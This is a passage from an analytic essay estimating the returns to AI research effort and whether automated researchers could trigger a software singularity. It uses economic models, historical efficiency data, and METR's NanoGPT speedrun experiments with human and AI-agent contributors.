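The chess estimate also uses an unusual measure of research effort, the number of tests run. This measures experiments more than people, so the estimate may be closer to a return on experiment compute than to a return on researchers. The prospect of progress may also increase the number of tests, since developers probably run more when they have promising ideas to try, as in 2020, when neural networks for judging positions gave Stockfish a sudden jump in strength. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this but could not find one, and they note that the bias could go in either direction.

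### Four fields with one growth rate each

For other kinds of software, the literature usually gives only an average rate of improvement over a decade or two, and a single number is not enough to determine the model's exponents. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of plausible values, called a prior, and narrows it using the data. Their prior for r had a median of 1 and a 90% interval from about 0.03 to 37. They measured research input by counting the authors who had published on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic papers.

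| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Period | Median r | 90% interval | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (training) | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

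Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and the figure here is about how many trials it needs. SAT solvers search for a way to make a logical formula true. Linear programming finds the best value of a quantity, such as profit, subject to a list of constraints.

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and that estimate is the least well supported of the four. It relies on a two-year doubling time that nobody had measured. Erdil and colleagues inferred it by combining the usual two-year doubling time of Moore's law with a statement, in a study of SAT solvers, that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

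The doubling times alone would be misleading. Computer vision improved more than twice as fast as SAT solving, but its estimated r is less than half as large because the number of people publishing on vision grew much faster.

The estimates of λ are also implausibly high. The median was above 1 in all four fields, ranging from 1.26 to 2.14. Taken literally, this means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, as though researchers never repeated each other's work and became more productive in larger groups. There is too little data to estimate λ and β separately, and analysts hope that errors in the two cancel out in the ratio. The errors may well cancel if growth was steady, but a single average growth rate doesn't show whether it was.

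The vision estimate, which later authors often use as their starting point, also depends on how efficiency is measured. The nine-month doubling time comes from a statistical model of many image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown tracked the training compute needed to match AlexNet and estimated a doubling time of 16 months. If research input grew at the same rate in both periods, the slower figure would lower the shortcut estimate from 1.45 to about 0.8. Their measure holds performance fixed at AlexNet's level, so it leaves out gains that appear only in larger and better models. A company with a fixed stock of chips might also miss some of those gains.

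### Estimates for language models

Language models matter most here because they are the most likely basis for automated AI research, but the fields covered so far don't include them. There are two main attempts to estimate r with language models in mind.

Forethought begins with the vision estimate and adjusts it by judgement. It also considers algorithms in general, whose median efficiency on problems with large datasets rose by 28% a year over several decades. American computer programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year from 1970 to 2014, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4. Forethought advises being especially cautious about this figure. Most programmers don't do research on algorithms, so their number is a poor measure of the effort behind the gains.

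Forethought then adjusts r upward for two reasons. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains from other improvements, such as better post-training and methods that let a model think faster, and this might as much as double r. New capabilities, which efficiency measures mostly miss, might double it again. Forethought's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. It lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed, because researchers could then no longer run more and larger experiments each year.

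Both ranges are informed guesses without stated confidence levels. The upward adjustments are the most doubtful, because no measurement supports a factor of two in either case. Forethought defends the higher values by pointing out that an r above 1 is not unusual. Davidson has estimated a historical r of about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, although these figures may be too high. So the low returns in the economy as a whole are a poor guide to a rapidly improving technology, at least until it approaches its physical limits.

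Ho and Whitfill used data on language models directly and tried two measures of research input. One was the number of papers that combined deep learning with natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. They applied the Bayesian method to these counts and to published estimates of training efficiency. The central estimate was higher than their estimates for vision and reinforcement learning, and its 90% interval was entirely above 1.

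Their other measure came from OpenAI's accounts and staff numbers after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They treated research input as a combination of labour and compute, and needed four numbers:

- Spending on compute grew at a rate of about 1.3 a year in natural logarithms, or 3.7-fold.
- Staff grew at a rate of about 0.85, or 2.3-fold.
- Training efficiency grew at a rate of about 1.1, or threefold.
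- Compute made up about two-thirds of the cost of research.

The last number is used to weight compute and labor. In a competitive market, an input's share of the budget should match its marginal contribution. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute's share was 59%. Counting only research staff, including their equity, and using a broader definition of research raises that share to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used the middle of this range.

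Combined research input therefore grew at about 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96. The compute share has little effect on this result, since r is 0.99 with a share of 59% and 0.93 with 75%. For the same technology, r is above 1 when estimated from paper counts and almost exactly 1 when estimated from company data. Tadepalli's later pooled estimate of 1.07 is also very close to the threshold of 1.

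The company estimate is much more sensitive to the rate of software progress. Ho and Whitfill assumed a threefold gain a year, whereas Ho's more recent best guess is tenfold, with an interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Using tenfold in the same calculation doubles r to 2.0, and the ends of his interval give 0.6 and 3.4. Refining the economic model will not settle whether r is above or below 1 until somebody measures the past gains more precisely.

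### Labour or hardware?

The calculation from OpenAI's data gives the return to labour and compute together. A software singularity requires more researchers on the same chips, so it depends on the return to labour alone. That return is hard to infer from a period when both inputs grew.

Suppose, using rounded but realistic figures, that software efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, the middle of a threefold to fourfold range, and that the hardware for research grows fourfold. The number of researchers triples, but the new ones are less able on average, so quality-adjusted labour only doubles. With a duplication penalty of 0.7, that doubling counts as 2^0.7, or about a 1.6-fold increase.

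If labour caused all the progress, the return is ln 3.5 / ln 1.6, or about 2.7, which is far above the threshold. If hardware caused all of it, the return is ln 3.5 / ln 4, or about 0.9. The second case is worse for a software singularity than a return of 0.9 to labour would be, because the 0.9 is the return to hardware. The return to labour would be zero, so extra researchers would add nothing.

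Both extremes are implausible. A common compromise is the Cobb–Douglas function, in which research input equals hardware^s × labour^(1 − s), where s is the weight given to hardware. Doubling labour alone multiplies research input by 2^(1 − s), which is less than a doubling, so the return to labour is the return to the combined input multiplied by 1 − s.

| Hardware's share (s) | Return to both inputs together | Return to labour on fixed hardware |
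|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.67 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The return to labour drops below 1 once hardware's share exceeds about 36%. That threshold would be about 31% if software improved threefold a year and about 40% if it improved fourfold. Every row of the table is based on the same historical record, which is compatible with a strong acceleration, a rapid slowdown and anything in between.

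A share of 0.4 would be right if researchers with a tenth of their present compute worked 2.5 times more slowly, but people in the field can only guess at that number. Ho and Whitfill's budget share of two-thirds is better documented, but it depends on the assumption about competitive markets and describes one company at one time. They make the same correction for fixed hardware, which cuts all their estimates to a third and puts every one below 1. The Cobb–Douglas form may itself make the corrected estimates too high or too low, depending on how well extra thinking can replace missing experiments.

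The labour figure in the example also includes the duplication penalty. That is appropriate if better software makes each AI researcher faster. If it instead increases the number of AI researchers, the extra copies will repeat some of each other's work, and the returns in the last column will be about 30% lower. With a hardware share of 0.2, for instance, the return to labour would fall from 1.5 to roughly 1.1.

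### Errors in the inputs and outputs

Even if labour and hardware could be separated perfectly, the labour would still be hard to count. Most studies count published authors or papers, which misses work done elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let a signal skip some of the layers in a neural network. Language models depend on these connections, but they came largely from computer vision research, so a count of language papers leaves that effort out.

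A count of OpenAI's staff also omits the academic research it draws on. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including universities would lower the growth rate of research input and raise r. The size of the correction depends on how much academic work is useful at the scale of the leading models, which may be very little. Bloom and colleagues had the same problem with the price of artificial light, which they left out of their study because they could not work out how to count all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had made light cheaper.

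Where we draw the boundaries of a field affects estimates of r most when the field is new. The number of people working on the leading chess programs can grow tenfold from a handful in a few years, while the number working on all game-playing programs barely changes. For the same improvement in chess, counting only the chess researchers would give a low r, and counting all the game researchers would give a high one.

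Changes in the quality of researchers have a similar effect. In the example above, the number of researchers tripled but labour adjusted for quality only doubled. With all progress credited to labour and no duplication penalty, r is 1.1 using the headcount and 1.8 using the adjusted figure. Studies that use headcounts have therefore underestimated r if the average quality of AI researchers fell as the field expanded, and overestimated it if the field attracted more capable people as salaries rose. No study of AI software has measured how researcher quality has changed.

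On the output side, errors in the estimated rate of software progress carry over into r. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes a possible source of error in the 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The data behind that estimate do not fully capture the quality of each developer's algorithms, and developers may choose how much compute to use partly based on the quality that the data miss. If developers with better methods also tend to train larger models, for example, a statistical fit will have trouble separating the effects of methods and compute. If the rate of progress were overestimated ninefold, which Whitfill considers possible, an estimated r of 1 would really be about 0.1.

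The records are also short. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant, although they suspect that reasoning models increased it. If progress did speed up, the average hides the change, and growth was not as steady as the shortcut requires. In chess, where the data were good enough to check, the shortcut produced a threefold error.

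The largest omission may be new capabilities. Every estimate in this literature measures how much less compute a fixed result came to require, and none gives full credit for systems that can do things their predecessors could not. Forethought considers new capabilities much more important than efficiency gains, which seems right, since no number of copies of GPT-2 could do useful AI research. Counting new capabilities would raise r if a somewhat more intelligent researcher is worth many ordinary ones. But Ho and Whitfill point out that a model with intelligence as its output would need a measure of how fast intelligence has grown, and it has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r. There is not yet an agreed way to convert a gain in intelligence into a number of researchers, so it is unclear whether counting new capabilities would raise or lower r.

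## Can the past return be extended to a research effort many times larger?

If the past relation between research and efficiency held, a sudden tenfold increase in research input would make AI software about eight times as efficient within a year, and progress would then slow to roughly its old pace. Extending the relation that far seems defensible, because leading AI companies have expanded their staff by about that much since 2022, although it took them years. Nobody has experience of a thousandfold increase, and for large enough increases the standard model produces absurd results.

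### A tenfold surge

The example below is illustrative arithmetic, not a forecast. It uses the Jones model and leaves out feedback, so extra researchers improve AI software but the better software does not add to the research effort. The starting values are Tadepalli's pooled estimates of 92 log points (about 2.5-fold) for annual efficiency growth and 1.07 for r. The duplication penalty λ of 0.7 is a guess. Since r equals λ/β, β is about 0.65.

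Suppose research input rises tenfold overnight and then stays constant. The growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *R*^λ, so it jumps by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five, to 461 log points a year. A full year at that rate would make the software 100 times as efficient, but the rate starts falling immediately because each gain makes the next one harder to find.

To work out the actual gain, we can integrate the model's equation over time. As Tadepalli shows, *A*^β rises in step with cumulative research, after the discount for duplicated work. If efficiency starts at 1 and *g* is the growth rate just after the surge (4.61 a year in natural logarithms), then after *t* years

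*A* = (1 + β × *g* × *t*)^(1/β)

After one year the bracket equals about 4.0, which gives an efficiency of 8.4. The table compares this with two other paths, one where the original research input stays constant and one where it keeps growing about 2.4-fold a year, as it has recently.

| Years since the surge | Efficiency after a tenfold surge | Growth rate by then (log points a year) | Efficiency with the original input held constant | Efficiency with input growing 2.4-fold a year |
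|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4× | 115 | 2.1× | 2.5× |
| 2 | 20× | 66 | 3.4× | 6.3× |
| 3 | 34× | 46 | 4.8× | 16× |
| 5 | 70× | 29 | 8.4× | 99× |

The enlarged team does in one year what the original team would have done in five, or in ten if no work were duplicated. Software progress falls back to its old rate after about 16 months and keeps slowing. After four and a half years, a developer that had kept expanding at the usual pace would have better software than the enlarged team.

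A larger surge would not prevent the slowdown. In this model the growth rate *t* years after a surge is 1/(β*t* + 1/*g*). Team size affects only *g*, and β*t* comes to dominate as the years pass. A thousandfold surge would bring a gain of about 760-fold in the first year, but growth would fall to 151 log points a year by the end of that year, not far above the 115 that follows a tenfold surge.

Efficiency keeps growing at a steady pace only if research input grows too. To keep efficiency growing at 92 log points a year, research input has to grow by 86 log points a year (92/1.07), the 2.4-fold growth in the table. Keeping up the pace of the first day after the surge would take 74-fold growth every year. A company that had gone from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 would need about 740,000 a year later. Tadepalli compares this need for growing input to the need for population growth in economic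 models, where a fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth.

The eightfold figure depends heavily on λ, the least certain number in the example. With r still at 1.07, a λ of 0.4, close to the estimate for computer chess, gives a first-year gain of about fivefold, and a λ of 1 gives elevenfold. Changing r has a similar effect. With λ at 0.7, the gain is about fourfold if r is 0.5 and sixteenfold if r is 2. An r of 1 is a threshold only when better software adds to the research effort, so it has no special significance here. A one-off surge in spending speeds up progress whether r is above or below 1.

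The example also assumes that all past progress came from staff. If some of it came from growing stocks of chips, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the example suggests.

### Sudden increases and parallel work

Jones wrote his model for economies in which research input grows by a few per cent a year. AI companies have grown much faster, but a company whose staff grows 2.4-fold a year still takes two years and eight months to grow tenfold. In that time it can train recruits, buy chips and use early results to guide later work. We can therefore learn something from past data about what a research effort ten times as large can do, but much less about what happens when the increase comes all at once.

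The model has no limit on how much research can happen at the same time. With the numbers from the example, it implies that a millionfold increase in research input would make software about 150 times as efficient on the first day. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes. They would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and some discoveries can only come after others.

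Ho and Whitfill describe a possible fix by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra research can achieve. Adding many more researchers would then help a great deal only as the software improved. This removes the absurd result, but it makes the model harder to estimate, and the data are already too sparse for the simpler version.

The duplication penalty allows for the same difficulty more mildly. But λ is the same for research efforts of every size, and there is no good reason to expect the ten-thousandth researcher to duplicate work at the same rate as the hundredth.

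The penalty may also be larger for AI researchers than for people. New human recruits bring different training and hunches, whereas copies of one AI model are likely to try similar things. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent (a model that works on a task by itself) to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples in an orchard, leaving few within reach of a second robot. In a forum version of the note, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, they conclude that one agent can be as good as one human, "but two agents are not as good as two humans". They guess, on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents in March 2026 could advance an optimisation problem by about as much as a month of professional effort before they stopped making progress. Each new generation of models would then bring a single jump in progress.

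A research effort can grow without adding parallel workers. If every researcher worked ten times faster, they would duplicate no more work than before, and the growth rate in the example would rise tenfold instead of fivefold. The first-year gain would be about 20-fold. People can't speed up this much, but AI researchers might, so automation could produce larger gains than hiring for the same nominal increase in effort. This calculation assumes that experiments also finish ten times faster. If they don't, the researchers will spend much of their time waiting for results.

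### Can quantity replace quality?

In the Jones model, research input is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. That seems implausible, because a thousand students could run many more experiments than he could but might never think of the one worth running.

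Tadepalli's alternative treats research as a collection of tasks that must all get done. Weak researchers can do only some of the tasks, so adding more of them helps until the remaining tasks limit output. In his model, if AI workers are unlimited but can do only a share α of the tasks, research output can rise by at most a factor of (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

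With his central value of 0.61 for σ, unlimited workers who could do half the tasks would raise research output at most sixfold. If they could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. These limits are sensitive to σ, which he takes from models of the wider economy because nobody has measured it for AI research tasks. Across the range of σ he considers, the limit for workers who can do half the tasks varies from twofold to nearly 60-fold. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, but across the whole range, if the new workers can't do some of the tasks, hiring more of them eventually achieves almost nothing.

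Tadepalli still allows quantity to replace quality within each task, which he admits is the same assumption on a smaller scale. It is easier to accept there because ten mediocre programmers can probably match one good one at a task like writing routine tests, and the model classifies any task they can't do at all as impossible for them.

This objection is strongest when the added researchers are people. A company that hires ten times as many researchers in a year will have to accept weaker candidates, so its research input will rise less than tenfold even if no one duplicates work. The objection is much weaker if the new researchers are AI systems that match the best human experts at every task, since every copy would be as good as the first. Better researchers might also be worth more than the model allows. If one Radford is worth more than any number of students, a small improvement in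 ability could achieve more than a large increase in numbers. This is a reason to expect more than the example's eightfold gain, but we can't say how much more, because no one knows how many extra researchers a given improvement in ability would match.

### Have researchers already taken the easy gains?

Researchers can make each discovery only once. Tadepalli gives two examples of large gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. The exponent β allows for this only as a smooth increase in difficulty, so it can't represent a field that works through a stock of good ideas and then needs far more effort to find the next one.

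In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho suspects that large gains at a fixed training budget are hard to find, because otherwise somebody would have found them already. That is a reasonable guess about today's researchers but a weaker one about a much larger effort. Before the transformer appeared in 2017, one could have said the same about replacements for the LSTM. Ho accepts that he can't rule out a flood of such discoveries, and that believers in the scenario will reply that much more capable researchers would succeed where people have not.

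Ideally, we would have a record of how the research effort needed for an improvement of a given size changed as improvements accumulated on fixed hardware. One such record exists, for a very small problem.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public race to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must reach a fixed loss on a fixed sample of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips, and may change nearly everything else about the training. The model started as the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. Because the chips never changed, the whole speed-up came from software.

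In July, METR (2026) estimated how much human work the records had taken. Two of the most prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records, mostly on ideas that failed. Together, those records made training 9.8% faster, so each 1% took about 14 hours. METR also used a language model, Opus 4.6, to estimate the effort behind every record from its code and the discussion around it. The model's total for the same six records was about 37% below the contributors' figure, so METR scaled up all the model's estimates to match.

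Each 1% gain in the later part of the race took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. The whole race took about 1,650 hours, worth roughly $250,000.

The cost of each 1% gain jumped around the nineteenth record, in January 2025, from about $200 to more than ten times that. It then stopped rising. While training time fell from about three minutes to a minute and a half, each 1% gain took roughly the same effort at the end as at the beginning.

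The cheap early gains came mostly from borrowed ideas. In an earlier note, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by the origin of their ideas. Only one of the first 20 was an original invention, the Muon optimiser, compared with a third of the later ones. Ideas imported directly from papers and software libraries sped up training 6.7-fold, adapted ideas 3.0-fold, and inventions 1.6-fold. METR's later study estimated that a 1% gain took about two hours of effort with an imported idea and about eight times that with an invented one. The early cost of $200 therefore leaves out what other people spent developing the borrowed ideas. The later cost is probably a better guide for frontier research, which has fewer places to borrow from.

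In the Jones model, a steady cost for each 1% means that β is close to zero, so the surge in the example would never fade. METR doubts that the cost would stay steady over a wider range. With the example's β of 0.65, doubling the speed should raise the cost of the next 1% by only 57%, say from $2,000 to $3,100. The estimates of effort are probably too rough to reveal a change of that size. For one record, the contributor remembered 40 hours of work, while the language model had estimated about seven.

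We can also calculate r directly from these figures, but the result is very uncertain. Between the nineteenth record and the last, cumulative spending rose from about $50,000 to $250,000, which is 2.3 doublings, while speed rose by 1.2 doublings. That gives an r of about 0.5. But the $50,000 leaves out all the published research used in the early records. Including it would make the proportional increase in spending much smaller and r higher, perhaps far above 1. The steady cost per gain is the more useful finding because it does not depend on where we start counting.

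### Returns to spending on AI agents

METR then gave six AI models the same problem, with up to $10,000 each for running the model and renting chips. Each agent started from the 78th record and had 32 H100s and about five days. To compare the agents with people, METR introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

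GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved nothing, as their apparent gains were timing noise that disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best was Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, human contributors would have achieved about 4% for $10,000. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two models' changes, which he described as "mostly fiddling with knobs", and would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's.

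The horizons depend a great deal on what a human gain costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

How the gains changed with spending is more informative than the horizons. Human gains rose roughly in line with spending, so the last $2,500 achieved about as much as the first $2,500. The better agents gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of their budgets, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 achieved about as much as going from $500 to $1,000. GPT-5.5 wrote around 650 versions of its solution, most of which rearranged the same few settings. Cunningham and Shetty's orchard describes this fairly well, and it suggests that ten times as many of these agents would have found little more than one did.

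The agents' costs were probably higher than necessary. Experiments made up 70–90% of the spending in most runs, partly because the agents had all 32 chips available the whole time. METR thinks a better set-up would make the same gains cheaper but not much larger. The 78th record already included some improvements that other AI agents had found, so some of the easiest improvements were no longer available.

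The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* noted that METR had not tested the newest models. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* includes several of them, in 153 runs on a separate version of the race limited to optimisers. Its results cannot be compared with METR's, but they can be used to compare models. The starting score was 3,290 and the human record was 2,600, where lower is better. In the first 24 hours, Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 41% of that gap, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%. After more than a week, Fable 5 had closed 82%. None of the models beat the human record.

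Better researchers therefore made a large difference on this problem, as the reply to the quality objection would predict. Even Fable 5, though, made about as much progress in the first day as in the following week. Models in such races may also have memorized human solutions. When METR started agents from an older record in the main race, Opus 4.7 wrote that it was applying "known speedrun improvements" and reproduced later human ideas. METR excluded those runs from its results and found no sign of such knowledge in the runs that began at the 78th record.

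### What a small, fixed task leaves out

The speedrun took 1,650 hours of human work over two years, which is less than one person works full-time in a single year. The steady cost of $2,500 was measured with so little effort that it cannot be used to predict what would happen if 10,000 people worked on the problem at once, since most of them would presumably have the same few ideas. METR also could not count people who tried but never set a record, so the true cost of each gain is higher.

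Contestants also always have the same goal, which is to reach a set loss sooner. The race therefore can't measure progress towards systems that do new things, and nobody has to decide which problem is worth solving. Checking an idea takes a few runs of under two minutes each, while METR notes that properly testing a new pretraining method on a leading company's model may take millions of dollars of compute.

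The small scale matters because some of the largest historical gains grew with the size of the model. Some ideas from the speedrun have worked at much larger scale. For example, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon. Other ideas may only help a model with 124 million parameters. The small scale may be why progress in the race looks slower than the headline estimates when measured in arithmetic operations instead of minutes. METR's earlier note cites two analyses that go back to the original GPT-2 of 2019. Parker Whitfill found a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware, which is probably the source of the 700-fold figure that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues use. Hans Gundlach, who used the race to measure falling costs in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, found a reduction of about 75-fold. Both found that the number of operations needed fell only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold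 a year. Much of the 707-fold speed-up came from getting more operations per second out of the same chips, for example by using less precise arithmetic.

METR's study also measures agents working alone. Most AI researchers use AI as an assistant, and a person who chooses the direction and leaves the tuning to an agent might do better than either would alone. METR expects this if people use the agents wisely, but warns that in one of its earlier trials people did worse with AI help than without it.

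### Experiments that would measure the return

Ho and Whitfill think that analysts have learned most of what they can from historical records, and that we would now learn more from experiments. They propose one in which researchers train models with old and new algorithms on old and new datasets, to measure how much algorithms and data each contributed to past gains. If better data explained most of those gains, they might consider a software singularity less likely, although AI systems can also filter data and write new training problems.

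They also suggest giving researchers compute budgets at random and comparing how much each group discovers. Randomising matters because companies tend to give more chips to the teams with the most promising ideas, so a simple comparison of teams with more and fewer chips would exaggerate what the chips contributed. No one seems to have published an experiment of this kind, and a company would understandably hesitate to allocate its scarcest resource at random.

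Scaling experiments, the other kind they recommend, would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The main example so far is the work by Gundlach and colleagues on transformers and LSTMs. Epoch AI cites another by Khatri and colleagues (2025), in which better algorithms for reinforcement learning changed how quickly performance improved with compute. Gundlach's team ran small experiments because it had little compute. Only a few companies could repeat them at the scale of a leading model, and those companies have commercial reasons to keep the results private. Epoch AI would also like to see a proper estimate of progress in post-training.

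None of these experiments varies the number of researchers, although the effect of a surge depends on it. Varying it would be very expensive with people but is affordable with AI agents. An experimenter could set one agent, ten agents and a hundred agents to work on the same problem, with the same total budget for experiments, and see how much more the larger groups found. METR's runs come close, but they varied how much a single agent spent. A trial with groups of different sizes would give a direct estimate of λ for AI researchers, at least on small problems, to replace the guess of 0.7 in the example.

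## Would a shortage of compute for experiments stop the gains?

When a company adds researchers but no chips, each researcher can run fewer experiments. Whether software progress then stalls depends on how well extra thinking can replace the missing experiments, which the elasticity of substitution σ measures. The first attempt to estimate σ inside AI companies produced two opposite answers from the same data. Much of the disagreement is about how large an experiment must be for researchers to learn anything useful about a leading model.

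### Why researchers need experiments

Researchers have to train a model with a new method to find out whether it works. They test most ideas on small models because large ones cost too much, but the results don't always hold for large models. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", a remark Epoch AI cites as evidence that companies need large experiments. Small tests can also lead researchers to reject ideas that would work on larger models. Training a model to reason at length, or to follow human feedback, would probably have been wasted effort on GPT-2, but both became important for models at least as large as GPT-4.

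If such cases are typical, near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. These are test runs close in size to a company's largest training runs. Forethought gives the example of a run that uses 1% of a company's compute.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a shortage of compute for experiments, rather than of researchers, holds AI companies back. It quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, who guessed that the programme would go about five times faster with ten times more compute. If ten times as much of everything would speed it up at most tenfold, then in a Cobb–Douglas model ten times the staff alone would speed it up at most twofold, and a hundred times the staff at most fourfold. One person's guess is weak evidence for these limits, and the calculation doesn't cover staff who are much better than today's.

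### A production function for research

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). If *K* is experiment compute and *L* is labour, research input is

*F* = [γ × *K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × *L*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute counts relative to labour. *F* replaces *R* in the Jones model, so the pace of software progress is proportional to *F*^λ. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function.

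Suppose γ is 0.5, both inputs start at 1, and AI systems raise labour 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is −1, so

*F* = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/100) = 1.98

Research input barely doubles. A millionfold increase in labour would do no better, because the compute term sets a ceiling of 2. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5, so

*F* = (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √100)² = 5.5² = 30.25

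Here a millionfold increase in labour would raise research input about 250,000-fold. If λ is 0.7, the 100-fold increase makes software progress 1.6 times as fast in the first case and 11 times as fast in the second.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for a software singularity. They assume full automation of AI research on a fixed stock of chips. In the terms of the Jones model, progress then keeps accelerating under these conditions:

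- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in a model without experiments.
- If σ is exactly 1, r × (1 − γ) must be above 1, which is the correction for fixed hardware that Ho and Whitfill make.
- If σ is below 1, β must be below 0, so that improvements get easier to find as the software gets better.

If σ is below 1, the condition for an explosion is very demanding, because improvements would have to get easier to find. In that case, an unchanging team of human researchers could produce an explosion without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. So in this model, a σ of 0.99 rules out a lasting acceleration almost as firmly as a σ of 0.5, although it would allow a far larger temporary one.

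### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what companies bought as prices changed. A firm that minimises its costs will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ measures how strongly it responds:

ln(*K*/*H*) = σ × ln(*w*/*p*) + constant

Here *H* is the number of human staff, *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of compute. If the price of compute halves relative to the wage and the firm doubles its compute per employee, σ is 1.

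The panel covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Most of its 27 observations, each for one firm in one year, are of DeepMind and OpenAI. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu took wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where they could, and otherwise estimated wages from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the rental rate of the chips each firm was probably using, adjusted for the chips' speed.

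They had no direct record of research compute, so they added up Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute behind each firm's models in a given year and divided by three. They chose three because a press report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training. They applied that ratio to every firm in every year and call the result their coarsest variable.

The baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Its standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 in a simulation that allows for errors in the data. The other specification replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm could run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. It gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 in the simulation. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically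 indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages stay flat, and a company quadruples its training compute and its research compute without hiring anyone. The company now uses four times as much compute per employee at half the relative price, so σ is 2. But each near-frontier experiment now needs four times the compute at half the price, so it costs twice as much as before. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per employee, so if we measure experiments instead of raw compute, σ is 0.

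The gap survived most of the checks:

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Full panel | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But a different calculation of compute prices lowers the baseline estimate to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold, though only about one standard error from it.

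Neither estimate deserves much weight. Research compute is always a third of training compute in these data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. The estimate of −0.10 therefore depends entirely on changes in headcount and can't show how firms adjusted their experiments. The baseline estimate counts every increase in the size of training runs as an increase in research compute, although companies enlarged those runs to get better models and probably not to save on researchers.

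Whitfill and Wu also suggest a test of the baseline, but it can't distinguish between the two models. If the baseline were right, controlling for training compute should not change the estimate. With that control, the estimate collapsed. But research compute is fixed at a third of training compute, so controlling for training compute also removes the variation in research compute.

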